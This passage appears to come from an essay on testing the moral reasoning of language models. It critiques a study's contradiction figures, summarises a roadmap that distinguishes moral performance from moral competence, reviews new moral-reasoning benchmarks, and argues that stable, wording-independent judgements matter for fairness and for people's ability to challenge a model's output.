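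Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between answers given under the same ethical theory. They wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three theories, put them to three small open models, and translated the answers into formal logic with the help of AI agents and human annotators. They emphasise contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is 7 of 9 pairs of answers, from one scenario under deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. The scenario is about lying to a mother with dementia who asks for her dead husband. Across all scenarios and theories, the paper's tables give 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

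Even the 18% is hard to interpret, because the prompts were not paraphrases. One contained the claim that lying to the mother violated a universal duty, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Another contained the claim that telling her the truth put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, followed by the same question. "This" therefore referred to lying in one prompt and to telling the truth in the other, and each prompt included an argument against the act. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In the paper's worked example from this scenario, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. These answers differ in emphasis, but a person could easily believe both.

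### What else to test besides consistency

Haas and colleagues (2026) published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models have moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the roadmap's central distinction is between moral performance (producing appropriate answers) and moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). A model that had memorised the usual answers to published dilemmas could perform well without being competent.

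The roadmap calls for new questions that the model cannot have seen in training, including some designed to keep it from guessing the expected answer. It also calls for repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats, as paraphrase studies do, and for varying both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should take the party into account, but its answer should not change with the day of the week.

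Moral norms also vary between cultures, and the roadmap suggests this may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem of pluralism a little differently, as one model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without a stable standpoint of its own. Both problems make it harder to say what the correct answer from a model would be.

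Other researchers have started to build tests along these lines. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for pointing out the morally relevant features in advance and for rarely checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. According to MINT Lab, models generally outperformed non-experts on standard scenarios in that study, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones. *MOREBENCH* (2025) grades the reasoning as well as the conclusion, using criteria written by experts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should not matter. This needs no answer key, but a model that picked out the same wrong features every time would pass.

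The roadmap argues that competence matters even when a model's answers are good, because nobody can test every case a model will meet, and a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to do well on the untested ones. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, does not believe that current models have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

### Why stability still matters

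Stability can be useful even where people cannot agree on the correct answer. If a hospital ethics committee used a model to help rank patients, doctors and families would want to know in advance how it weighed age against waiting time, so that they could object to the weighting. If the model's ranking changed from day to day, they would have nothing definite to challenge. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct than an occasional one, but it affects every similar case until someone finds it.

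Equal treatment is another reason to want stable judgements. If two people did the same thing in the same circumstances, it seems unfair for a model to condemn one and clear the other, whichever verdict is right. Realists, relativists and people who think the case has no unique solution can all accept this. This kind of fairness is limited, because a model that condemns everyone, as model B does, also treats people equally.

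By this standard, sensitivity to wording is worse than random variation. If a model clears the narrator in 70% of runs however the question is worded, everyone who asks has the same chance of being cleared. If it instead clears everyone who asks "Was it acceptable?" and condemns everyone who asks "Was it wrong?", the verdict depends on how a person happens to phrase the question. People who already feel guilty may be more likely to ask whether they were wrong, and so more likely to be condemned.
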